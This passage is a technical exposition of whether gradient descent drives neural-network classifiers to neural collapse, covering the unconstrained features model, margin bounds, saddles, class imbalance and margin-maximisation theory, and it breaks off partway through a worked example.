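# Does gradient descent lead classifiers to neural collapse? What is proved and unproved about the whole training path

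## Neural collapse, implicit bias and what counts as a full trajectory

Neural collapse is a geometric pattern that appears in the last layer of many neural-network classifiers when training continues after the network labels its training examples correctly. The network's internal representations of training images in the same class shrink towards a single point, the points for different classes spread out as evenly as geometry allows, and the final layer's weights line up with them. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured this pattern on seven image datasets and three families of network and named it. The usual training objective has no term that rewards such symmetry. The question is therefore whether gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, itself tends to produce this arrangement,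 and if so from which starting weights, in which networks and after how long.

### The classifier and its training

The classifiers in question have two parts. All the layers except the last turn an input x into a feature vector h, a list of d numbers. The last layer is linear. It has a weight matrix W with one row wₖ for each of the K classes, plus a bias bₖ, and it computes K scores, the logits zₖ = wₖ·h + bₖ. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. For a training example whose correct class is k, the cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability on class k, which works out as

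log(1 + Σ exp(zⱼ − zₖ)), with the sum running over the wrong classes j.

Only the differences between logits matter here. An example's margin is the correct logit minus the largest wrong one, and it is positive exactly when the network labels the example correctly.

Modern classifiers are overparameterised, meaning that they have more than enough weights to fit every training label. Gradient descent fits them by moving all the weights a small step at a time in the direction that lowers the loss fastest; stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with a small random batch of examples per step. Theorists usually study gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, which turns training into a differential equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) for the weights θ. Collect the features of all training examples as the columns of a matrix H, the predicted probabilities in P, and the correct answers (a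 one for the right class, zeros elsewhere) in Y. The last layer then obeys

dW/dt = (Y − P)Hᵀ.

Each row of W moves towards the features of its own class and away from those of other classes, in proportion to the error in the predicted probabilities. An example contributes almost nothing once the network gives its correct class a probability near 1.

### The four properties

Let μₖ be the mean feature of class k over its training examples, μ the mean over all classes, and M the matrix whose columns are the centred class means μₖ − μ. Papyan and colleagues define collapse by four limits as training proceeds:

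- NC1, vanishing within-class variability: the covariance of the features around their own class mean, Σ_W, tends to zero.
- NC2, convergence to a simplex equiangular tight frame (simplex ETF): the centred class means become equally long, and the cosine between any two of them tends to −1/(K−1).
- NC3, self-duality: W and M become proportional, so that Wᵀ/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖ tends to zero, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.
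- NC4, nearest class mean: the class with the highest logit becomes the class whose mean μₖ lies closest to h.

If K unit vectors all have the same pairwise cosine c, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K−1)c. This cannot be negative, so c ≥ −1/(K−1), with equality only when the vectors sum to zero. At this bound, two classes give opposite vectors, and three give vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart. With four classes the bound is −1/3, and the vectors (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1) reach it because each has squared length 3 and any two have inner product −1. They point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron, about 109.5 degrees apart. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet the bound is about −0.001, so class means that reach it are nearly perpendicular.

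Papyan and colleagues proved that if NC1 and NC2 hold exactly, and the last layer is the best one for those features, either by least squares or by the widest margin, then NC3 and NC4 follow. NC4 can be derived by expanding the squared distance ‖h − μₖ‖² into ‖h − μ‖² − 2(μₖ − μ)·(h − μ) + ‖μₖ − μ‖². The first term is the same for every class, and so is the last, because NC2 makes the centred means equally long. The nearest mean is therefore the one with the largest inner product (μₖ − μ)·(h − μ). With W proportional to Mᵀ and the matching bias, the logits rank the classes by this same inner product. So most of the difficulty in explaining collapse is in showing why the features bunch together and why their means take up this one arrangement.

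### What the 2020 experiments measured

Papyan and colleagues trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on seven standard image-classification benchmarks (MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR10, CIFAR100, SVHN, STL10 and ImageNet). They minimised cross-entropy using SGD with momentum 0.9, for 300 epochs (passes through the data) on ImageNet and 350 on the rest, and divided the learning rate by ten twice during training. Every run used weight decay, which shrinks the weights at each step, at a strength of 0.0001 on ImageNet and 0.0005 elsewhere. They trained 480 models over a sweep of learning rates. For each of the 21 combinations of dataset and network, they kept the model with the lowest test error at the last epoch.

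They studied what they call the terminal phase of training, which begins when the training error first reaches zero. Because several of the datasets contain mislabelled images, they marked its start in practice at 99.9% training accuracy, or 99.6% for ImageNet. In their plots, the spread of the class-mean lengths, the deviation of the cosines from −1/(K−1), and the distance between the normalised W and M all decline as training proceeds. The within-class scatter, relative to the scatter between classes, keeps falling well after the terminal phase has begun.

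The paper shows these declines as curves, without a table of end values; Han, Papyan and Donoho (2020) released the underlying numbers separately as *Data for "Prevalence of Neural Collapse"*. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, later trained a small ResNet on FashionMNIST following the 2020 recipe. With SGD, the NC1 measure fell 99.3% from the start of training to the end, finishing at 0.05, while NC2 fell 63.0% to 0.29 and NC3 fell 75.1% to 0.35. The features had bunched tightly, but the angles and the alignment were still some way from the ideal. Zhao and colleagues observe that such measures typically level off at small positive values in finite training, so no strict test exists for whether a given network "has" collapsed. Even the bunching has exceptions, as Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) found in *Limitations of Neural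 Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, where VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 kept a non-negligible scatter within classes.

The only table of results in the 2020 paper gives test accuracy. Between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch, accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset, and the median change across all 21 was a gain of 0.35 percentage points. It fell in the other three, with the largest drop, from 65.04% to 62.38%, for DenseNet on ImageNet. The experimenters had picked each model by its test error at the last epoch, which biases the comparison somewhat in favour of the end of training.

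NC1 to NC3 concern only the training data. Papyan and colleagues did check NC4 on test images, by counting how often the network chose a different class from the one with the nearest training mean, and the disagreement tended to zero. Accounts differ on whether the features of new images also bunch together. In an interview with AIhub, *Investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), the original researchers reported seeing collapse on test data too, "but at a much slower rate". Hui and colleagues concluded that collapse does not occur on test data. Under their strict definition, the scatter on new inputs must vanish as training time goes to infinity, for a training set of any fixed size. In their ResNet18 experiment on CIFAR-10, the scatter appeared to approach zero on the training images but not on the test images. They also note that a network can collapse perfectly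 on its training set and still behave like a random function on everything else. The theorems about gradient descent and collapse concern training examples, so a proof of collapse in this sense does not by itself imply anything about accuracy on new ones.

### Why fitting the data does not settle the geometry

A network can reach low training loss without forming a simplex ETF. With four classes again, suppose the feature vectors lie in a flat cross, along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and each class's weight vector points the same way as its features. The network labels every example correctly, but the cross violates NC2 because the cosines are −1 within each opposite pair and 0 otherwise. Let s be the length of a weight vector times the length of a feature vector. An example's loss is log(1 + 2e^(−s) + e^(−2s)) for the cross and log(1 + 3e^(−4s/3)) for the tetrahedron. At s = 10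 the losses are about 0.00009 and 0.000005. The tetrahedron has the lower loss at equal s, but a cross with s = 14 has a loss of only 0.0000017, lower than the tetrahedron's at s = 10. Tilting the arms of the cross a little, or scattering each class's features around their mean, doesn't change this basic behavior. As long as every margin stays positive, enlarging the weights still drives the loss towards zero.

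An overparameterised network can therefore fit its data in infinitely many ways, the great majority of them without collapse. If training still ends near collapse time after time, something must favour that outcome. This preference is called implicit bias, the tendency of a training algorithm to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, without an explicit penalty steering it there. Research on implicit bias mainly aims to explain why networks with more parameters than examples still do well on new data, and *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) surveys this wider subject.

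The best-understood case is a linear classifier on fixed features. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that gradient descent then moves towards the classifier with the widest margin, although the loss function has no margin term. They also stressed that this bias depends on the algorithm, and that an adaptive method such as Adam, which rescales the step for each weight, changes it. Their theorem determines only the last-layer weights W once the features stop changing, so it cannot explain why the features would move to the corners of a simplex.

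The same work points out that cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, because the loss on an example is the logarithm of one plus something positive. Once every margin is positive, multiplying the last layer's weights by a number larger than one lowers the loss further, so no finite set of weights is best. Under gradient flow without a penalty, the weights grow without bound as the loss approaches zero, but their direction, the weights divided by their norm, can converge. NC2 and NC3 suit this setting because they involve only angles and relative lengths. NC1 needs more care. If the features grow, the raw scatter Σ_W may not shrink even while each class tightens relative to its distance from the others, so the experiments divide the within-class scatter by the between-class scatter. The 2020 runs also used weight decay, which holds the norms down, so they solved a slightly different problem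 from the penalty-free one. Researchers disagree about whether collapse depends on weight decay.

### The argument in six claims

Most proofs use the unconstrained features model, which discards the inputs and all the layers but the last, and treats every feature vector as a freely trainable parameter. In that model W follows the equation above, and the features follow the corresponding equation dH/dt = Wᵀ(Y − P). The case that gradient-based training leads to collapse then rests on six claims, any of which can fail while the others hold.

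1. Training fits the data. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse*, proved a central theorem about the model that starts from a moment when the total loss lies below log 2, about 0.69. Below that level every example's own loss is under log 2 as well, which makes every margin positive. Four classes with one example each and all logits at zero start from 4 log 4, about 5.55. Ji and colleagues left the stretch in between to future work.

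2. The weights converge in direction. The normalised weights and features must approach one limit and not keep turning for ever. The theorem of Ji and colleagues describes every limit point the normalised path may have, which is slightly less than saying there is only one. Many results on implicit bias simply assume convergence, a habit that *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) criticises on the ground that nobody can check the assumption in advance.

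3. The limit is a KKT point of a margin problem. The problem is to find the smallest W and H, measured by ½‖W‖² + ½‖H‖², for which every correct logit exceeds every wrong one by at least 1. A KKT (Karush–Kuhn–Tucker) point satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum under constraints: the pull towards smaller weights exactly balances the push from the constraints that bind.

4. That KKT point is the global optimum. The constraints involve products of W and H, so the problem is not convex, and a KKT point may be a mere saddle. The flat cross is an example. Ji and colleagues showed that it lies in the direction of a KKT point although better arrangements exist arbitrarily close to it. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, single out this step as a critical gap in the earlier proofs.

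5. The global optimum is collapse. This is pure geometry, with no training in it, and Ji and colleagues proved it for the unconstrained features model with equally many examples in each class.

6. The simplified model stands for a real network. Theorists work with free features because deep networks are so hard to analyse, as Hong and Ling (2024), in *Beyond Unconstrained Features*, acknowledge. In a real network one shared set of weights computes every feature from its input, so a step that improves one feature moves the others too, and some inputs are harder to pull together than others. *CÆNL* (2026), a paper on choosing training examples, draws the same boundary: an analysis with free features links an objective to its best geometry and leaves the feature learning of a general finite network outside.

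Claims about neural collapse come in three strengths. The weakest is that collapse is optimal, which concerns only the shape of the best solution. A stronger claim is that training converges to collapse. This requires showing that training fits the data and then ends at the best solution rather than at a saddle, and for a real network it also requires the simplified model to be faithful. The strongest claim is that training reaches collapse in a usable amount of time. This doesn't follow from convergence, because training may approach its limit too slowly for any practical run to get close.

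### Three phases of one path

A full trajectory runs from the initial weights to the limit of infinite time and divides roughly into three phases. In the early phase, the weights are near their starting values. If the features also barely move, the network is in the lazy regime. In the middle phase, the network fits the data as logits separate and margins turn positive. In the late phase, the network classifies every training example correctly, the norms grow, and only the direction of the weights matters for the geometry.

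A small case shows how different the speeds are. Take four classes with one example each in the unconstrained features model, without biases, and start with W and H already in the same simplex ETF position, W = H = rS, where S is the identity matrix minus 1/4 in every entry. Symmetry then keeps the shape fixed and only the size r changes. Every logit gap equals r², so the margin is m = r². If q is the probability on each wrong class, then Y − P = 4qS, which gives dr/dt = 4qr and hence

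dm/dt = 8qm, with q = e^(−m)/(1 + 3e^(−m)).

The margin m grows slowly at first because m is small, and slowly at the end because q is small. It takes about 2.5 units of gradient-flow time (for gradient descent, roughly the number of steps times the step size) to go from 0.01 to 1, and 5.4 more to reach 5. Going from 5 to 10 takes about 307 units, and from 10 to 20 about 3.2 million. The theorem of Ji and colleagues applies only once the total loss is below log 2, which happens when m passes 2.8.

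This path began in the collapsed shape, so its shape did not need to change. A path that enters the late phase in another shape has to change it while the same shrinking factor Y − P slows every movement. For this reason, Garrod and colleagues argue that results about the limit alone can leave out important behavior, since a path may stay near a non-collapsed saddle for a very long time or move away from collapse before approaching it.

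Real training shows a similar gap between fitting and collapsing. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, Rupa (2026) trained with cross-entropy alone, using Adam and a decaying learning rate. Training accuracy was 100% from epoch 10, but the NC1 measure stayed above 0.076 for all 600 epochs. Rupa's strict criterion for collapse was 0.01.

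## Why collapse is the widest-margin arrangement

The claim that collapse is the global optimum depends on a bound showing that, for a fixed total size of weights and features, no arrangement has a wider margin than the collapsed one. The proof takes a few lines of algebra in the unconstrained features model, where every feature vector is a free parameter.

### The unconstrained features model

Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020) proposed this model in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, the same year that Papyan and colleagues named neural collapse. The usual justification for free features is that a heavily overparameterised network can map its training images to almost any set of points in feature space. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) offer some evidence for this in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*. They trained networks on random labels, so the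 images carried no information about their classes, and the networks still collapsed.

Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022) point out in *Imbalance Trouble* that the model, free features under a linear classifier, is also a two-layer linear network, with no activation function between the layers. With K classes and n examples in each, there are N = nK training examples. The input for example i is a one-hot vector eᵢ, with a one in position i and zeros elsewhere. The first layer has weight matrix H and maps eᵢ to Heᵢ, which is column i of H, the feature vector hᵢ. The second layer has weight matrix W and maps hᵢ to the logits Whᵢ. Theorists can therefore use results about linear networks to study the model.

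The drawback is that the features no longer reflect which inputs are similar. Any two different one-hot vectors are at right angles, so the features of two cat photographs are as far apart as those of a cat and a truck. The model also has no features for an image outside the training set.

### The margin bound

Let m be the smallest margin over all training examples, and leave out the biases. Ji and colleagues proved that for any W and H

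m ≤ (‖W‖² + ‖H‖²) / (2(K − 1)√n),

and that, for nonzero weights, the two sides are equal only when W and H are collapsed and ‖W‖ = ‖H‖. The proof has four steps.

1. Subtract the average row of W from every row. This shifts all K logits of an example by the same amount, so the margins stay the same, and ‖W‖ cannot grow. The rows now sum to zero, and so do the logits of each example.
2. Take an example of class k with feature h. Its correct logit wₖ·h exceeds each of the K − 1 wrong logits by at least m. Add up these K − 1 inequalities. The wrong logits sum to −wₖ·h, which leaves K(wₖ·h) ≥ (K − 1)m.
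3. The inner product wₖ·h is at most ½(‖wₖ‖²/√n + √n‖h‖²), because a product of two lengths never exceeds the average of their squares.
4. Combine steps 2 and 3 and add up over all nK examples. Each wₖ appears n times, so the total is ½√n(‖W‖² + ‖H‖²) ≥ n(K − 1)m, which rearranges to the bound.

The factor √n arises because each row of W is used for n examples, while each feature vector is used for one. The total squared norm needed to produce a given logit is therefore smallest when wₖ is √n times as long as the features of its class.

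Collapse follows when every step holds with equality. Step 3 does so only if wₖ = √n·h for every example in class k, so all the features in a class are equal (NC1) and point in the same direction as wₖ (NC3). Step 2 does so only if each example's wrong logits are all equal. Since the rows sum to zero, wⱼ·wₖ is then −‖wₖ‖²/(K − 1) for every other class j. Because wⱼ·wₖ = wₖ·wⱼ, all the rows have the same length, so the cosine between any two is −1/(K − 1), which is NC2.

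Four classes with one example each make an easy check. Let W = H = S, the matrix with 3/4 on the diagonal and −1/4 elsewhere, whose columns form a simplex ETF. The squared entries of S add up to 3, so the right-hand side is (3 + 3)/(2·3·1) = 1. The logits are WH = S² = S, so the correct logit is 3/4, every wrong one is −1/4, and the margin is also 1. The flat cross, two perpendicular pairs of opposite vectors in a plane, has a smaller margin when the squared entries of W and H have the same total of 6. Its correct logit is again 3/4, but the wrong ones are −3/4, 0 and 0, so the margin is only 3/4. The cross makes the opposite class's logit lower than necessary, while the two neighbouring classes set the margin.

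The same reasoning applies to the cross-entropy loss. Ji and colleagues showed that among all W and H with the same ‖W‖² + ‖H‖², the loss is lowest exactly when W and H are collapsed and ‖W‖ = ‖H‖. An example's loss increases with the sum of exp(−gap) over the wrong classes, where a gap is the correct logit minus a wrong one. The exponential function is convex, so unequal gaps give a higher loss than equal gaps with the same average. Collapse therefore gives the lowest loss at every finite weight size, not only in the limit where the smallest margin alone determines the loss.

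The bound holds for any feature dimension d, but W and H can reach it only if d is at least K − 1, because K vectors with pairwise cosines of −1/(K − 1) span K − 1 dimensions. Standard networks have more than enough. Zhu and colleagues note that a ResNet typically has 512 feature dimensions for the 10 classes of CIFAR10 and 2,048 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

### Adding a penalty

Without a penalty the loss has no minimum at finite weights, so there is no ordinary landscape of minima and saddles to map. Zhu and colleagues therefore studied the objective

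average cross-entropy + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖² + (λ_b/2)‖b‖²,

with all three penalty strengths positive. This is not quite the weight decay of real training, which acts on the weights of the lower layers and not on the features. Zhu and colleagues argue that the two are close, since small weights in every layer keep the features small when the inputs are bounded.

They proved two theorems for balanced classes (equal numbers of examples in each class). If d ≥ K, every global minimum is collapsed. If d > K, every other critical point (a point where the gradient is zero) is a strict saddle (the loss curves downwards in at least one direction), so there are no bad local minima where a method that only goes downhill could get stuck.

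Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss*, obtained similar results for the squared loss, which measures the squared distance between the logits and the one-hot label. The penalty has to be mild, with λ_W·λ_H below 1/(NK), because otherwise the best solution is to set all weights and features to zero. Below that threshold, every global minimum satisfies NC1 and NC3. When d ≥ K, the class means form a simplex ETF if the penalty on the bias is small enough, and they move towards K mutually perpendicular vectors as that penalty grows. Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026), in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, showed that subtracting the overall mean from K perpendicular vectors of equal length leaves a simplex ETF, so the two shapes differ only by a shift. Papyan and colleagues defined NC2 by centred means, so both shapes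 satisfy it.

Both groups expected the saddle result to hold at d = K as well, and Gu and Shen (2024) proved this for both losses in *Geometric Analysis of Unconstrained Feature Models with d=K*. In the cross-entropy case, the predicted probabilities for each example add up to one, as do the entries of its one-hot label. Every column of Y − P therefore adds up to zero, so the matrix has rank at most K − 1. At a critical point, neither W nor H can have higher rank than Y − P, so if d is at least K, feature space contains a direction that neither uses. At a saddle, moving W and H along that direction can lower the loss.

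Adding a small component of size δ along this unused direction to both W and H leaves the logits unchanged to first order, because the old weights and features have no component along that direction. The product of the two new components changes the logits by an amount of order δ², and with the right choice of components this change lowers the loss. The penalty also rises by an amount of order δ². The loss falls by more than the penalty rises whenever the largest singular value of (Y − P)/N exceeds √(λ_W·λ_H). If it doesn't, the critical point is already a global minimum.

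A flat cross of the right size is one of these saddles. Its unused direction is perpendicular to the plane, and Ji and colleagues worked out the escape along it, which raises one pair of opposite arms and lowers the other. Let the arms point along (±1, 0, z) and (0, ±1, −z), all rescaled to length one. The margin is then (1 + 2z²)/(1 + z²) until z² reaches 1/2, where the cross has become a regular tetrahedron with a margin of 4/3. At z = 0.1 the margin has risen only from 1 to about 1.01. Its rate of change at z = 0 is exactly zero, so the gradient at the cross has no component along the tilt.

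### Unbalanced classes and crowded feature spaces

The simplex ETF is the best arrangement only under the conditions of these theorems: balanced classes, free features, and enough dimensions.

Thrampoulidis and colleagues worked out the widest-margin arrangement when some classes have more examples than others. They considered the margin problem without a penalty, with d ≥ K − 1 and one size for all majority classes and another for all minority classes. At the optimum, every correct logit is 1 − 1/K and every wrong one is −1/K, as in the balanced case, so all the margins are still equal. The weights and features that produce these logits differ from the balanced case, and come from the singular value decomposition of the logit matrix. The features of each class still coincide, but the classifier no longer lines up with the class means, and the vectors have unequal lengths and angles.

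For four classes, two with 50 examples and two with 5, the formulas make the majority classes' weight vectors about 1.4 times as long as the minority classes'. The cosine is about −0.46 between the two majority vectors and about +0.08 between the two minority vectors, whereas it is −0.33 for every pair in a simplex ETF. As the imbalance grows without limit, the two minority vectors merge.

Thrampoulidis and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on unbalanced versions of CIFAR10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The learned geometry approached their prediction significantly faster than it approached the simplex ETF, but the fit got worse as the imbalance increased. The penalty may be one reason. Under cross-entropy, it doesn't affect the optimal shape for balanced classes, but for unbalanced classes the optimal shape matches the prediction only in the limit as the penalty shrinks to zero. The prediction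 also depends on the assumption that the features are free. *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Feature Model (2024)* restricts the features to nonnegative values, as a ReLU does, and arrives at another geometry for unbalanced classes.

The other condition fails when the classes outnumber the feature dimensions by two or more, as they do in language models, where every possible next token is a class. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues, 2026) looks for the arrangements that maximise the smallest margin in this case, with all weight and feature vectors fixed at length one and no biases. In two dimensions, the classes form a regular polygon. For K between d + 2 and 2d, the best arrangements are exactly those in which every two weight vectors are at least 90 degrees apart and the features again equal the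 weights of their class. Any K of the 2d unit vectors that point in either direction along the coordinate axes form such an arrangement. The flat cross is the case K = 4, d = 2, so it is optimal in a plane, although it is a saddle in a feature space with more dimensions.

Several arrangements can tie for the widest margin in this range. For example, six classes in four dimensions can form a tetrahedron plus a perpendicular pair of opposite vectors, or two equilateral triangles in perpendicular planes. Which of the two has the lower cross-entropy loss depends on the temperature, a number that divides the logits. When K grows without limit and d stays fixed, the class vectors spread evenly over the whole sphere.

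### What an optimum leaves open

These theorems identify the best solutions, but training may not reach them. Gradient flow that starts at W = H = 0 never moves, and flow that starts exactly in the flat cross stays flat. Thrampoulidis and colleagues proved that, as the penalty shrinks to zero, the penalised minimum approaches the widest-margin arrangement in direction. But their result concerns a sequence of optima, one for each penalty strength, and Garrod and colleagues point out that it left open whether gradient flow without a penalty approaches the same arrangement, even with balanced classes.

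Zhu and colleagues reply that gradient descent from random starting weights almost surely avoids strict saddles, so starts such as the exact cross have probability zero. If every critical point except collapse is a strict saddle, any method that can escape saddles will end at collapse, whatever path it takes. To test this, they trained ResNet18 networks on MNIST and CIFAR10 with SGD, Adam and L-BFGS, which also uses estimates of curvature. All three methods reached collapse, and the researchers concluded that the cause is the geometry of the problem, not the bias of a particular algorithm. Ji and colleagues proved a counterpart without the penalty. They showed that from any arrangement other than collapse with ‖W‖ = ‖H‖, some small change lowers the loss while keeping the total size fixed to first order.

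The guarantee for the penalised problem applies in the limit of infinite time, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their landscape analysis gives no rate of convergence. Near a saddle, the downward slope can be almost flat, as with the slightly tilted cross. Without a penalty, the gradient also shrinks as the weights grow. So whether the reply holds depends on where training without a penalty ends and how long it stays near saddles on the way.

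## Where unregularised training ends, and endpoints that are not collapse

Without a penalty, the loss has no minimum at finite weights, so theorems about penalised minima do not determine where gradient flow goes. Margin-maximisation theory identifies the endpoint exactly for linear classifiers, but for networks, including the unconstrained features model, it only narrows the endpoint down to the KKT points of a margin problem, some of which are not collapsed.

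### From linear classifiers to homogeneous networks

Take a linear classifier for two classes, with fixed inputs xᵢ, labels yᵢ = ±1 and a weight vector w. The margin of example i is mᵢ = yᵢ(w·xᵢ), and gradient flow on the logistic loss gives

dw/dt = Σ sᵢyᵢxᵢ, with sᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(mᵢ)).

Once the margins are large, sᵢ is close to exp(−mᵢ), so an example whose margin is 5 above the smallest has less than 1% of the weight in the gradient that the smallest-margin example has. In the long run only the examples with the smallest margins matter, and w points along a positive combination of them. That is the KKT condition for the widest-margin classifier, and because the margin problem for a linear classifier is convex, any point that satisfies it is the global optimum. This is the reasoning behind the theorem of Soudry and colleagues.

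Convergence is slow. With a single input of length one, dm/dt is about exp(−m), so m grows like log t. The gradient is always a combination of the inputs, so any part of the starting weights at right angles to all of them never changes. That part's share of the length of w shrinks like 1/log t, so halving that share requires squaring the training time.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the theory to homogeneous networks. A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its outputs by c^L. Fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without bias terms have this property, with L equal to the number of layers, but biases and skip connections break it. In the unconstrained features model, doubling both W and H quadruples every logit, so L = 2.

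The normalised margin is m/ρ², where m is the smallest margin over the training set and ρ² = ‖W‖² + ‖H‖². The margin bound of Ji and colleagues implies that it is at most 1/(2(K − 1)√n), and only collapse with ‖W‖ = ‖H‖ reaches this value.

### Why the weights grow and their direction settles

In the unconstrained features model, the two flow equations combine into a formula for the growth of the weights:

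½ d(ρ²)/dt = 2 Σ pⱼ(zₖ − zⱼ).

The sum runs over every example and every wrong class j, pⱼ is the probability on that class, and k is the correct class. When every margin is positive, every term is positive and the weights grow. They grow without bound, because if ρ stayed bounded, the probabilities on wrong classes would stay above some fixed positive number, and so would the size of the gradient. The loss would then keep falling at a fixed minimum rate until it went below zero, which is impossible.

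Lyu and Li worked out how fast this happens. For L = 2, ρ² grows like log t and the loss falls like 1/(t log t). When they trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with a constant learning rate, its normalised margin was still slowly increasing after 10,000 epochs.

Lyu and Li's main tool is a smoothed normalised margin, computed from the loss instead of from the single worst example. With the exponential loss 𝓛 it is log(1/𝓛)/ρ^L, and for N examples it differs from the true normalised margin by at most log N/ρ^L, which shrinks like 1/log t. They proved that the smoothed margin never falls once the loss is below a threshold, and that it rises whenever the direction of the weights turns. Since the smoothed margin is bounded above, the amount of turning is limited, so there are arbitrarily late times at which the direction is almost still.

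At such a moment, the velocity of the weights points almost exactly along the weights themselves. The velocity is a positive combination of the gradients of the gaps between correct and wrong logits, and the smallest gaps contribute nearly all of it. The weights are therefore close to a positive combination of the gradients of the smallest gaps. This is again the KKT condition, this time for finding the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. So every limit point of the direction lies along a KKT point.

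The argument still allows the direction to keep turning for ever, ever more slowly, and Lyu and Li constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which it circles in this way. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, ruled this out for networks built from linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers. (This is Ziwei Ji, not the Wenlong Ji of "Ji and colleagues".) They showed that the path of the normalised weights has finite length, so the direction converges. Their proof covers two classes, and they expect the same tools to work for cross-entropy with more classes. In their experiments on CIFAR images, the normalised margins settled in both a bias-free AlexNet, whose architecture the theorem covers, and a standard DenseNet, whose architecture it does not.

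### When a KKT point has the widest margin

For a network, the margin problem is not convex, so a KKT point need not be the best solution. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) examines several architectures and shows that fully connected linear networks with a single output end at the global optimum, whatever their depth. Each layer's matrix approaches rank one and aligns with its neighbours, so only one vector remains to be determined, as in a linear classifier.

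The result fails for two-layer ReLU networks. Vardi and colleagues constructed a dataset on which gradient flow from random weights has a positive probability of ending at a KKT point that is not even a local optimum. Stronger assumptions can restore the guarantee. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021) proves that a two-layer network with leaky ReLU activations reaches the globally widest margin on symmetric, linearly separable data, provided the starting weights are small enough. The probability of success is about 99.8% at width 10 and rises with width.

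The unconstrained features model is a fully connected linear network, but it has K outputs, one for each class, so the positive theorem of Vardi and colleagues doesn't cover it. The logit matrix WH of a collapsed solution has rank K − 1, but matrices of lower rank can also label every example correctly.

### Balancedness and its conservation law

One feature of the endpoint follows from the flow equations alone. Let E stand for Y − P, the matrix of errors in the predicted probabilities, so that dW/dt = EHᵀ and dH/dt = WᵀE. By the product rule,

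d(WᵀW)/dt = WᵀEHᵀ + HEᵀW,

d(HHᵀ)/dt = WᵀEHᵀ + HEᵀW.

The right-hand sides are identical, so WᵀW − HHᵀ keeps its initial value throughout training, even before the network fits any data. The derivation works for any loss that depends on W and H only through the logits WH.

Weights are balanced when this difference is zero. Other weights never become balanced, but Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026) point out in *The Implicit Bias of Depth* that the normalised weights do in the limit, because the fixed difference is divided by ρ², which grows without bound. Since ρ² grows like log t, the normalised imbalance shrinks like 1/log t.

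Suppose four classes with one example each start in the collapsed shape with ‖W‖² = 5 and ‖H‖² = 1. The difference between the two stays at 4 throughout training. When the margin reaches 10, after roughly 300 units of gradient-flow time, ρ² is about 60, with ‖W‖² about 32 and ‖H‖² about 28. The difference equals only 1% of ρ² once the margin reaches about 67, which takes more than 10²⁶ units. A start near zero avoids this wait because the difference is tiny from the beginning.

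Balance makes ‖W‖ and ‖H‖ equal in the limit, as the widest margin requires. It also forces W and H to use the same directions in feature space with the same strength. But it doesn't imply collapse, since with one example per class, W and H are balanced whenever they are the same symmetric matrix.

### What the log 2 condition assumes

Ji and colleagues applied the theory of Lyu and Li to neural collapse. Their Theorem 3.2 concerns the unconstrained features model with n examples in each of K classes, no biases, no penalty, and cross-entropy summed over all examples. If the loss is below log 2 at some time t₀, every limit point of the normalised weights (W, H)/ρ lies in the direction of a KKT point of the margin problem. A total loss below log 2 makes every margin positive, and the margins stay positive after t₀ because the loss never rises under gradient flow.

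Ji and colleagues justify the condition by noting that collapse appears only after training accuracy reaches 100%, but the condition is much stricter than perfect accuracy. For an average loss over n examples, the threshold is log(2)/n, the form used in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* (2023). With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10, the average loss must fall below 0.000014. A perfectly collapsed ten-class network reaches this threshold at a margin of 13.4. A network can label all 50,000 images correctly with an average loss of 0.01, which is a total loss of 500, far above log(2).

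Training from some starting points never meets the condition. One such starting point has four classes with one example each. Classes 1 and 2 have opposite weight vectors, each equal to the feature of its class, and the weights and features of classes 3 and 4 are all zero. The features of classes 1 and 2 push on the weights of class 3 with equal strength in opposite directions, so they cancel. The push on the feature of class 3 is its own weight vector minus the average weight vector, and both are zero. Class 3 therefore stays at zero, and so does class 4 by the same reasoning. Classes 1 and 2 keep separating and their weights grow without bound, but the model always assigns equal probability to all four classes on the examples from classes 3 and 4. The total loss approaches 2 log 4, about 2.77, and never comes near 0.69.

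A random start has probability zero of matching this pattern exactly, but the example shows that we need a separate proof that the loss falls below log 2 in the earlier part of training.

### Opposed pairs

Suppose now that the condition does hold. The flat cross then remains a possible endpoint. Ji and colleagues write it as two opposed pairs of classes, with one example in each class:

w₁ = h₁ = (1, −1, 0, 0), w₂ = h₂ = (−1, 1, 0, 0),

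w₃ = h₃ = (0, 0, 1, −1), w₄ = h₄ = (0, 0, −1, 1).

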